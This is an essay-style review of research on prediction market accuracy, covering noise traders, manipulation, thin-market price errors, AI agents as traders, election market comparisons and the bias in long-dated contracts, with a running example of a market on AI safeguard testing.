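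### Noise traders pay for the research

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, works out how much an informed person can earn from people who trade for other reasons. In his model, a single insider knows what an asset is worth. Noise traders, who have no special information, buy or sell random amounts. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. If the insider traded alone, market makers could infer what she knows from her order. The noise traders' orders hide hers, an effect Kyle calls camouflage.

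Her expected profit is

½ × s × N

where s is the standard deviation of the asset's value around the starting price and N is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. Suppose the tester's information typically moves her estimate by 10 points, and noise traders typically buy or sell a net 1,000 contracts. She can then expect to make about $50. (Kyle assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, so this is only a rough guide for a contract that pays a dollar or nothing.) To cover a $200 cost she would need noise of about 4,000 contracts. If she first had to do $5,000 worth of testing, she would need 100,000.

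In Kyle's model, prices are equally accurate however much noise trading there is. If noise traders double their orders, the insider doubles hers, and after one round of trading the price still reflects half of what she knows. If trading is continuous, the price reflects all of it by the end. But Kyle's insider is risk-neutral and already has her information. If she had to pay for it, whether she bought it would depend on the amount of noise trading.

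This is a problem for a market on whether testers will get past one model's safeguards against bioweapons questions. Football fans will bet on their team at poor odds, but few people would bet on a safeguard out of loyalty. Anyone who places a large order probably works for the company or has tested the model, so other traders have good reason to change their prices at once. In Kyle's model, with s at 10 points and noise of 1,000 contracts, it takes an order for 200 contracts to move the price by one cent. With noise of 100 contracts, an order for 20 is enough. Specialised questions therefore require expensive research but offer traders very little money to win. A broader question, such as which company will have the best model, attracts more casual bettors, but a tester's knowledge of one safeguard is worth less there.

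### Manipulators as a source of profit

Noise can also come from someone who wants to mislead the market. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to Kyle's model a trader who cares about the price itself and will lose money to move it toward a target. If other traders know which way he is likely to push, they allow for it, so his average target has no effect on prices. The part of his target they can't predict works like noise and raises the profit from informed trading. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average.

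In the tester's market, whether manipulation gets corrected can depend on how far it moves the price. Suppose an AI company wants to look safe and sells contracts until the price falls from 10% to 1%. If the tester still believes 15%, her expected profit rises from $12 to $277, which exceeds her $200 cost. She buys until the price reaches 15%, leaving the market more accurate than before the company sold. But if the company stops at 5%, her expected profit is only $70, so she stays out and the price is ten points too low instead of five. By her estimate, this costs the company about $58 on average, a small expense for favorable publicity.

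The argument therefore depends on informed traders being ready to enter. Hanson's explanation, in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, applies to markets in which "most anyone can play" and traders expect to win their bets against manipulators. He argues that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else carries on as before, but the prospect of such purchases leads other people to do research and bring money.

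Hanson considers the theory confirmed by laboratory experiments, but says it is not an absolute guarantee. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, present laboratory evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation. Grossman and Stiglitz's model also gives some reason for caution, because in it extra research only cancels out the extra noise. For a specialised AI question with perhaps a few dozen qualified people, most without trading accounts, I expect small price manipulations to go uncorrected more often than the theory suggests.

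### When better forecasters make money

A trader can know more than the market and still lose money, because on an order book she also has to decide how much to buy. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, one of whom works for Kalshi, worked out a rule for this. In its simplest form, she buys contracts in proportion to the gap between her forecast and the price. If her forecast is f, the price is p and the true probability is t, she buys 2(f − p) contracts, each worth t − p more than it costs. Her expected profit, before fees and price movements, is

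2(f − p)(t − p) = [(p − t)² − (f − t)²] + (f − p)²

The part in square brackets is her improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term, the squared distance between her forecast and the price, is always positive. She has to subtract from this total whatever she loses because her own purchases push the price up. On an automated market maker with the matching scoring rule, that loss exactly cancels the last term and leaves only her improvement in accuracy. In a deep order book, the loss may be close to zero.

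A forecaster can make money even when her estimate is less accurate than the market's. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens sells for 50 cents. A forecaster who puts the chance at 90% is further from the truth than the market, but she still buys a contract worth 60 cents for 50.

An accurate forecaster can still lose money if she bets badly. In an example from Gu and colleagues, three possible outcomes are priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and their true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. A forecaster who assigns them 61%, 39% and 0% has a better Brier score than the market. But if she bets only on the first outcome, where she disagrees with the market most, she pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5. Under the betting rule Gu and colleagues propose, she would also bet heavily against the second outcome and would come out ahead. They prove that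 essentially no other kind of rule guarantees an expected profit to everyone who beats the market's score, and even this one needs enough liquidity. An AI safety expert who has never traded would also have to learn how to bet, which raises her entry threshold.

### AI agents as cheap traders

An AI agent can read the rules of a thousand markets without losing focus, and it doesn't forgo consulting income to do so. If it cut the cost of a trade from $200 to $1, then with b at $1,000 and a price of 10%, errors as small as about one and a half percentage points would be worth correcting. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued that AI could get reasonably good information even from markets with $10 of trading.

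Early results from AI models trading with real money were poor. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. They lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could search the whole exchange for opportunities. Models that did more research or used more computing did no better.

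Gu and colleagues suggest that bad betting caused many such losses. They took 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on archived Kalshi and Polymarket questions and simulated what each model would have earned under different betting rules. The table shows four models' returns on money spent under their Brier-based rule. The two middle columns are the two parts of the profit formula.

| Model | From accuracy | From distance to the price | Total return |
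|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |

The first three models were more accurate than the market, and stronger models have come out since. But the simulation assumed that a model's purchases never moved the price. In a thin market they would, and most of the third column could disappear, in which case GPT-5.5 would have lost money.

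In a live test with real order books, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The researchers excluded markets with ambiguous rules and types of questions that language models are known to handle badly, and these exclusions might well rule out many questions about AI safety.

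Running costs matter when profits are this small. The agent made a profit of about $161 on 1,605 forecasts, or 10 cents per forecast. It would have lost money if computing had cost more than that per forecast. The owner of another agent, which trades on Manifold, estimates that it uses about $10 of computing a week and wins roughly the same amount in play money. Estimating probabilities is easier for that agent than finding markets worth trading in.

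Training an agent to trade better is also expensive, because every experiment on a live market uses up real money (*Beyond Forecasting*, 2026). Replaying old markets is cheaper. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four sets of Kalshi markets and found that a naive trading agent can lose its advantage to fees and bad bets.

It also takes a long time to find out whether an agent forecasts well. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of 0.02 on the market's Brier score takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A sponsor with a few dozen questions on AI safety would have to judge agents mainly by their record on other subjects.

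### Shared mistakes and private information

Running more agents helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade with each other on an LMSR. For each question, they bet on which of two answers was correct. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.70. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

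N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies this comes to 1.4, and for a thousand it is still 1.4. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone. Using 40 copies made no clear difference. Between models from different developers the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 but also made the model more accurate. These models are small by current standards, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the figures may be too high for leading models that forecast real events. Still, a price that a hundred agents have left unchanged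 may have had little more scrutiny than one that two agents have checked.

If many agents make the same mistake, they are in effect noise traders, and a tester who knows better can win their money. If the agents are right about everything public, her situation is like the one Grossman and Stiglitz described for very cheap information, where almost everyone agrees and there is little trade. Even if she knows something the agents don't, she has few people to win money from.

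The tester arrived at 15% after weeks of trying to break a model, and no agent can find the results of that work by reading the news. An agent could run similar tests on a public model, but someone would have to pay for them, and the reward for correcting the price would still be $12. Outsiders' agents can't test a model that a company keeps private. The company could give an agent its internal results, but it would decide whether the agent could trade on them.

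## What happens to errors in thin markets

It is hard to observe traders correcting an error because nobody usually knows how wrong a market price is. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) created the errors themselves by placing random bets on hundreds of small markets, then recorded how much of each price change other traders undid.

### Random pushes to 817 prices

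The experiment ran on Manifold, the play-money site, with bets placed between December 2023 and April 2024. The markets covered elections, wars, sport, interest rates and, in many cases, the speed of AI development. For each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to buy yes contracts until the price rose five points, buy no contracts until it fell five points, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

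Because the direction of each bet was random, the markets they pushed up and the markets they pushed down should otherwise have moved alike. The bets opened a ten-point gap between the two groups' average prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Reversion, the share of an artificial price change that later trading undoes, was therefore 25% in the first week and only another six percentage points over the next three weeks. The 60-day figure is less certain than the others because two months of news had moved prices in both groups, and a gap of anywhere from about three to eight points would fit the data.

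Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much more reversion, and had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of three points after a week. Earlier research had suggested that such pushes would fade quickly. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

To stretch their budget, the researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, Manifold's currency, to move by five points. At the time, 200 mana was worth about $2. They also skipped markets with fewer than ten traders. The markets they used had very little money in them, but an average of 27 people had traded in each.

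### Ten cents for undoing a push

Manifold's pricing formula shows how little a correction paid. Its automated market maker holds a stock of y yes contracts and n no contracts, and in a market that opened at 50%, the price of a yes contract is

n / (n + y)

When a trader spends x mana on yes contracts, the program adds x contracts of each kind to its stock. It then gives the trader enough yes contracts to bring y × n back to its previous value. The yes price rises because the program now has fewer yes contracts and more no contracts.

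Suppose the right price in one of the experiment's most expensive markets is 50%. The program holds about 1,895 contracts of each kind, and pushing the price to 55% costs 200 mana. A trader who knows the right price can then buy NO contracts until the price returns to 50%. She pays 181 mana for 381 contracts, which are worth about 190 mana on average, so her expected profit is just under 10 mana, or ten cents. The LMSR with b at $1,000 would pay about $5 for the same correction.

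Almost no one would enter a market to make ten cents, yet other traders reversed a quarter of the push within a week. Bots that look for mispriced markets do a large share of the trading on Manifold, and a bot that is already running can collect ten cents at a profit. Some people also care about their leaderboard rank.

The reward for correcting a price rises steeply with the size of the error, which may be why other traders took less than an hour to reverse the blogger's push from 5% to 95%. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest another reason: a 90-point jump looks like a mistake or a prank, while a five-point move still looks plausible.

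### Limited money and trust in the price

Errors may last for reasons other than low rewards. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders can adjust their bets at no cost whenever their turn comes, yet most of the price push remains.

The baseline simulation has eleven traders with 100 units of money each. One thinks the event is impossible, one thinks it is certain, and the others' estimates are evenly spaced in between. The price settles at 50%. An outsider then pushes it to 55%, and the traders bring it back only to about 53%. They dislike risk and have limited money, so none bets enough to cancel the push. The outsider also keeps his contracts, which affects the price much as a twelfth trader with a fixed opinion would. With more traders, there is more money to bet against the outsider, so the price returns faster and gets closer to 50%.

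Traders may also believe the new price. In another version of the simulation, they move their estimates toward the price they see. If they trust the price completely, they undo none of the push, because they see nothing to correct. This trust can be sensible, since a person who knows little about a question can't tell a random purchase from an informed one. For example, a five-point rise in a quiet market on an AI incident might come from a tester who has just found something.

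The experiment shows that errors last but doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. A sponsor would need to know this, because larger rewards would bring in traders who had stayed away because only ten cents was at stake, but would help less if everyone believed the wrong price.

### Busier markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared reversion in different kinds of market. The table shows how far traders had undone the push after a week. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of market behaved the same.

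| How the markets differed | Reversion with more | Reversion with less | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Trading in the last 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Total trading so far | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |

All five differences go in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Recent trading also separates the markets better than total trading does. A market that attracted many traders in its first week and none since has a high total but no one around to notice a new error.

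Errors lasted even in the busiest markets in the sample. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 per market, reversion after a week was 37%.

Only 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, so this comparison is the least certain of those that appear to show a large difference. The difference is plausible, though, because a trader who can quickly look up a second forecast can more easily notice that a price is odd and has less reason to trust the price itself. Questions that depend on a company's private test results rarely have a second forecast.

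The researchers did not control any of these traits. Questions that appear on Metaculus may have clearer rules or interest people who enjoy correcting prices. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the push in each kind of market, but it doesn't prove that adding traders would make errors disappear faster.

### Dollars instead of mana

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, which users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up on 110 of these markets, moving each price four percentage points up or down, with no control group. They spent an average of $15.72 per market and at most $175 on any one. By the same pricing formula, a trader who reversed an average push would have earned about 60 cents if the right price was near 50%.

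The gap started at eight points and shrank, but remained throughout the six days for which prices were available from every market, after which Manifold closed most of them. Reversion seemed faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with redeemable currency and 51% with mana. Replacing charity donations with dollars made no clear difference, but this hardly tested high stakes, since 60 cents is also far less than most people's time is worth.

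Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that errors of the same size would last longer in very large markets. Correcting them takes more money, which cautious traders may not want to risk and others may not have. An expensive purchase may also persuade onlookers that the buyer knows something.

A deeper market pays more for the same correction and so covers a trader's fixed costs more easily, which suggests that depth helps correct errors. But moving the price in a deeper market also takes more money. Which effect is stronger depends on whether attention or money is scarce. The larger reward helps if nobody is paying attention, but depth makes an error harder to fix if many people have noticed it and have already bet all they can afford. Nobody has settled this by moving prices at random in large markets, which would be very expensive.

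During the 2024 US presidential election, one trader built a position on Donald Trump worth more than $30 million on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, calculate that Polymarket's price for a Trump win averaged 59.5% over the last month of the campaign, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. They don't estimate how much of the difference this trader caused. Because Trump won, the higher price scored better, so the episode can't show whether a large error survived.

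### House races with $10,000 each

Crane and Strumpf used that election to compare market prices with poll-based forecasts. The table gives average daily Brier scores, where lower is better, and the amount traders spent on Kalshi's contracts.

| Contests | Money traded | Kalshi | Best poll-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
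| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The markets forecast better than the models in the contests that attracted the most money and worse in those that attracted the least. Kalshi opened the 24 district contracts six days before the election, and they drew an average of less than $10,000 each. Kalshi's score on these contracts was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The polling site FiveThirtyEight had the better score in 20 of the 24 districts.

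Traders could follow FiveThirtyEight's public forecast. Someone who bought one contract a day in each district, always on the side it favoured, would have made 58 cents for every dollar spent, before fees. The same strategy would have lost 92 cents per dollar in the national race. Low stakes would produce this pattern, in which profitable errors survive only where there is little money to win.

A few features of the data make the pattern less convincing. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't distinguish a thin-market effect from a bad week. Polls can miss in the same direction everywhere, so 24 races held on one day provide much less evidence than 24 independent events. The results also don't closely follow the amounts of money. The single contract on control of the House drew $424,000, not far below the average of about $530,000 per Senate race, yet the market did worse than the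 model on House control and slightly better in the Senate.

The markets beat the models by a large margin in the national race, but that result depends on a single outcome. Kalshi's average price for Trump was about 57%, while the models were near 50%. If he had lost, Kalshi would have scored worse than the models, at about 0.33 to their 0.25. The Senate comparison covers more separate contests, and the difference there was only 0.004.

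*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) found more accurate prices in busier markets, but all of its markets were large. The researchers took the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the most trading between January 2024 and March 2026, and had a clear outcome and a price from a week before it for 679 of them. They ranked these markets by attention, measured by volume, number of transactions and number of traders, and counted a price as good if it was within 25 percentage points of the outcome (0 or 100%).

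By this measure, 152 of the 171 markets with the most attention (89%) had good prices, compared with 363 of the other 508 (71%). But markets on hard questions are more likely to fail the measure, however well they are priced. A price of 50% counts as bad even when the event really has a 50% chance, while a contract on a candidate with no hope of winning passes easily. The high-attention markets that failed included the presidential race, football finals and a surprise attack on Iran. Mancino and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the difficulty of the events. Polymarket had more than 600,000 markets in the period, so even the least busy of the 1,000 was far from thin.

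### The small exchange that did best

Several studies of real markets have failed to find that more bettors make markets more accurate, although Asterisk reports this as settled in theory and in practice.

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was much smaller than the other two exchanges and limited each trader to $850 per contract.

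Part of the difference comes from the questions. Suppose every contract costs 95 cents on one exchange and 65 cents on another, and all the prices are right. The favored outcome will happen 95% of the time on the first exchange and only 65% of the time on the second, although neither has mispriced anything. Polymarket in particular carried many bets on questions such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would use a certain word in a speech.

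Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), written by a colleague of Clinton and Huang, reports that when they allowed for this, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Among markets on similar kinds of event, those with more trading were no more accurate than those with less.

Crane and Strumpf found the opposite ranking when they compared exchanges on the same contests on the same days. PredictIt's Brier score in the national race was 0.219, worse than Kalshi's 0.185, and it was slightly worse in the two battleground states and two Senate races it listed. The different measures explain some of this disagreement. PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53% and Polymarket's was almost 60%. Both prices are correct by Clinton and Huang's count, but the more confident one gets a better Brier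 score. Comparing identical contests is fairer, but this comparison covers only five, and most of PredictIt's deficit comes from one of them.

Crane and Strumpf explain their finding by arguing that PredictIt's cap stops people who trade for profit from outweighing people who bet on the party they like. On Kalshi, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Clinton and Huang think that Polymarket's lack of a cap lets a single rich trader impose his opinion on the price. A cap limits how much both well-informed and mistaken traders can stake, so its effect on accuracy depends on which of them has more money.

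Clinton told DL News that the paper was less about accuracy than about exchanges pricing the same event differently and their daily price changes being largely unrelated. A contract on Trump and a contract on Kamala Harris should together have cost $1, since one of them was almost certain to win, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. The presidential race was the most heavily traded market of all, so heavy trading evidently didn't remove even simple errors that take no political knowledge to correct. Fees and the cost of locking up money may have made the smallest errors unprofitable to correct.

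### Standing orders that hold back the price

Liquidity can also slow the correction of errors. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) studied short-term contracts on sport and financial prices on the exchange TradeSports. Prices in more liquid markets were no closer to the eventual outcomes, and were sometimes further away.

One explanation is that people who leave standing orders don't think hard enough about who will accept them. When news arrives, better-informed traders accept these old orders, and the price stays where it is until the orders run out. Tetlock's finding that standing orders lost money on average when they were filled at times of important news supports this explanation.

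In the tester's market, a large supply of careless orders would give her more reason to trade but make it harder for her to move the price. Suppose careless traders have left orders to sell 5,000 contracts at 11 cents. Buying them all would cost $550 and, if she is right that the chance is 15%, earn her an expected profit of $200, far more than the few dollars she could make in a thin market. If she has only $110 to spend, she can buy 1,000 contracts for an expected profit of $40, and the price stays at 11 cents.

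This problem is probably worst when the only person who knows better has a small budget. In a popular market, many informed traders can use up the old orders together.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found a similarly awkward result in 1,019 Polymarket markets. After controlling for topic and average price, the number of trades had no effect on a market's Brier score. Markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, normally a sign of poor liquidity, had better, meaning lower, scores. Each extra cent in the gap went with a large drop in the Brier score, about 0.04.

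Qin and Yang think specialised questions have wide gaps and attract specialists, while famous questions attract crowds who bet on a feeling. They don't conclude that high trading costs make prices better. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't observe who the specialists were, and the questions with wide gaps may have been easier in some way that topic and average price don't capture.

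### Play money and replication markets

Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared play-money and real-money markets in 2004. Rasooly and Rozzi quote their conclusion that "the essential ingredient" seems to be a motivated and knowledgeable community of traders, which suggests that real money isn't essential.

Events that Manifold's play-money markets priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. In one comparison of forecasts for the 2022 US midterm elections, Manifold beat real-money markets. Its Brier scores are only slightly worse than those of Metaculus.

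Mana was worth something, however. During the main experiment, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to a charity of their choice, and by May 2024 they had donated $316,000 this way. That April, Manifold announced that it would soon cut the donation value of mana by 90%. The number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week, so these users did care about the money. One successful trader said that he traded partly for charity, but that doing well on the site was also "somewhat of a badge of honour".

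Modest sums also seem to have been enough in small markets on scientific replication, where traders bet on whether a published result will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Anna Dreber and colleagues published the results of an early set of these markets in 2015, and Rasooly and Rozzi count them among the evidence that market prices predict at least as well as alternatives such as polls of experts.

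These successes fit the account of costs and rewards better than they first appear to. A scientist who has read the literature for years doesn't have to gather her information again, just as the tester had already done her weeks of testing. If the organisers also bring her to the market and explain the rules, a small reward or some professional curiosity may be enough to get her to take part. The same reward would not compensate an outsider for learning the field. For a market on AI safety, these examples suggest recruiting the few dozen people who already know the answer, if their employers allow it, before trying to attract a crowd.

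Matching the accuracy of a poll is a fairly low standard. A market that meets it has gathered much of what people know, but its price could still be several points from the best estimate those people could have given together.

### Errors that accuracy studies cannot see

Kalshi's head of media relations objected to Clinton and Huang's findings, arguing that the right test is calibration. A market is calibrated if events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other price. He told DL News that Kalshi is almost perfect by that test.

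A calibrated price can still contain a large error. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed Kalshi's markets up to the end of 2025, about 38% of which resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 38% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also hides errors that cancel out. If half of the markets priced at 40% should be at 35% and the other half at 45%, about 40% of them will resolve yes and the prices will look perfectly calibrated. Random upward and downward pushes on prices cancel in roughly this way.

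Such errors raise the Brier score only slightly. After a week, the average price in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment was still about 3.7 points from where it would otherwise have been. An error of that size adds 0.037 squared, or about 0.0014, to a market's expected Brier score. The difference between Kalshi's and FiveThirtyEight's scores in the House districts was about 35 times as large, and even that might have been due to a bad week. A study that compares the Brier scores of a thousand thin and busy markets could easily miss errors this small.

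The findings conflict less than they seem to, because small errors can last for weeks in quiet markets while those markets look as accurate as busy ones. Thin markets can also look much worse or better than they are because of their topics, so a comparison with busy markets is partly a comparison of topics. Le found that when a Kalshi contract cost 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time for political contracts and 69% for weather contracts.

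More money per trade doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than prices in single-contract trades. The pattern was weaker and less certain on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim that the large trades caused it.

### How to find out whether volume causes accuracy

Most comparisons of trading volume and accuracy have a timing problem. A market's total volume includes trades made after the answer had become fairly obvious, and a surprise can attract heavy trading because the earlier price was wrong. Smole (2025), an undergraduate thesis on Kalshi, addresses this by separating a market's final volume from its volume up to the time of the forecast. Prices in low-volume markets were substantially worse calibrated long before the outcome, though most markets were well calibrated near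 the end. This is better evidence that thin trading hurts accuracy than a comparison of total volumes, but busy and quiet markets still cover different questions.

Comparing the same question on two exchanges removes that difference, but the exchanges have different users, fees and limits. Traders also watch both prices, so a thin exchange's price can be accurate because it follows a deep exchange's price. Kalshi's presidential price, for example, followed Polymarket's closely from the day it opened.

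A change in the rules can come closer to an experiment. Polymarket began charging fees on cryptocurrency markets in January 2026, on some sports in February and on politics and most other topics in March. Qin and Yang compared markets that already had fees with markets that didn't yet, and estimate that the fees widened the gap between buying and selling prices by about 0.8 cents. They didn't test whether forecasts became worse, though the staggered dates would allow it. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) proposes a similar study of the arrival of professional market makers. It predicts that they will make trading cheaper well before they make forecasts noticeably better, but its methods have so far been tested only on artificial data.

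The most informative experiment would randomize liquidity as well as the price pushes that Rasooly and Rozzi randomized. Researchers could take several hundred similar questions, give half of them a market maker with a larger liquidity parameter b, and push some prices by five points and others by ten. If fixed costs keep traders away, errors should fade faster in the more liquid markets, and traders should undo a larger share of the ten-point pushes, which are worth about four times as much to correct. If traders are short of money, the same push should last longer in the more liquid markets. If traders believe the price they see, extra liquidity should make little difference unless it makes new research profitable.

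Such an experiment would produce results within weeks, because researchers can measure reversion before any of the questions resolve. This is a considerable advantage over counting correct forecasts when the questions are about AI risk, since many of those won't have an answer for years.

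## Distant, conditional and catastrophic outcomes

Suppose the tester's market covered the next five years instead of the next one. If she still puts the probability at 15% and the contract still costs 10 cents, the error is as large as before, but she may have to wait five years for her dollar. In that time, a safe investment at 5% a year would turn each dollar into $1.28. That rate is realistic, since The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported a 5.34% yield on ten-year US government bonds in early October.

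A 15% chance of a dollar in five years is therefore worth 11.8 cents to her today. She stops buying once the price reaches that, even if she has no other costs and doesn't mind risk. In an LMSR market with b set to $1,000, the wait cuts her expected profit from $12 to $1.63 in today's money. If payment were more than about eight years away, she wouldn't buy even at 10 cents.

Delay does even more to discourage people who think the price is too high. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents but the event has only a 5% chance. A bet against it ties up 90 cents and returns 95 cents on average, a gain of 5.6%, which a 5% investment matches in about 13 months. If the market takes longer than that to resolve, the contract stays overpriced. Beyond about 26 months, even someone who is certain that the event won't happen earns more by investing her 90 cents at 5%. The price in a long-dated market on an unlikely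 AI disaster can therefore overstate the danger even when every informed person knows it is too high.

In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler (2012) identified two effects of the interest traders lose on the money they stake. It keeps people out of the market, and it biases the price because the two sides put up unequal sums.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) gives a formula for which traders stay out of a market. Let β be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the market pays. At a price of p, a trader buys yes only if her estimate is above βp, and no only if it is below 1 − β(1 − p). The no-trade region is β − 1 wide, whatever the price. At 5% interest, that is five percentage points for a one-year market, 28 points for five years and 63 points for ten. Two people with the same interest rate must disagree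 by at least that much before they can bet with each other.

The formula applies to traders who hold their contracts to the end. The tester could instead sell next month if the price had risen to 15 cents. But her buyer would still have to wait almost five years, and would pay 15 cents only if they thought the chance was at least about 19%.

### Long-dated prices on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets, with more than 500,000 transactions, from the now-closed exchange Intrade. Contracts that cost 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those that cost 80 cents paid off 87.4%. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were further off more than 100 days before the outcome was known, and neither measure of trading volume made a significant difference.

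A patient trader could have made money from this bias. Page and Clemen tried a simple strategy on the half of the markets that opened later, buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it. It returned 9.55% on average, but the profit disappeared for a trader who required a return of 25% a year to tie up her money.

Le found a similar pattern in recent data. His average for Kalshi implies that a contract priced at 20 cents pays off about 20% of the time if it is in its last hour of trading, but only about 14% of the time if the answer is more than a month away. These figures compare different markets at different moments, so delay may not be the only cause. We can also infer little from them about questions that take five or ten years to answer. The longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days.

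Page and Clemen's model makes one wrong prediction that matters for AI risk. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that pays at most $1 in a year, but some traders did. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. If delay drives away everyone who trades for profit, the price of a ten-year contract on an AI disaster could depend largely on people who want to push it up or down.

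### Paying interest on positions

Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and in early 2026 they paid 3.25% and 4% a year respectively. At 4%, a bet against the overpriced 10-cent contract would beat a 5% investment if the contract resolved within about five years, compared with 13 months without interest. Antweiler proposed going further by investing each trader's cash in a portfolio suited to their attitude to risk.

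Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen thought the rate might have been too low for the best traders. A trader who earns 2% per trade can make over 10% in five trades, so she gives up much more than bank interest by locking up her money for a year.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the remedy in a simulation. In each of 400 markets, ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 each had $10,000 to trade with. The true probability was 5% or 95%. The copies didn't know it, but each saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. Maresca told them that the market would pay out in four days or in two years, and that they could put their spare cash into a safe investment or a risky one. Over two years, the safe investment paid 8% and the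 risky one 20% on average.

| | Four days | Two years | Two years with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. But when Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds of trading, the benefit of interest was too small to distinguish from chance.

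The simulation isolates the effect of delay better than real markets can. Distant questions are usually harder, but the simulated agents had equally good evidence for both horizons, and Maresca knew the right price. Maresca also could not yet have studied the question in real markets, because the exchanges had not been paying interest for long enough.

But the agents in the simulation were told in writing about the two-year wait and did not experience it, and they responded much as textbook economics prescribes. Maresca also left out cautious agents because they rarely traded in pilot runs. Those included were given their evidence and had only one market to consider.

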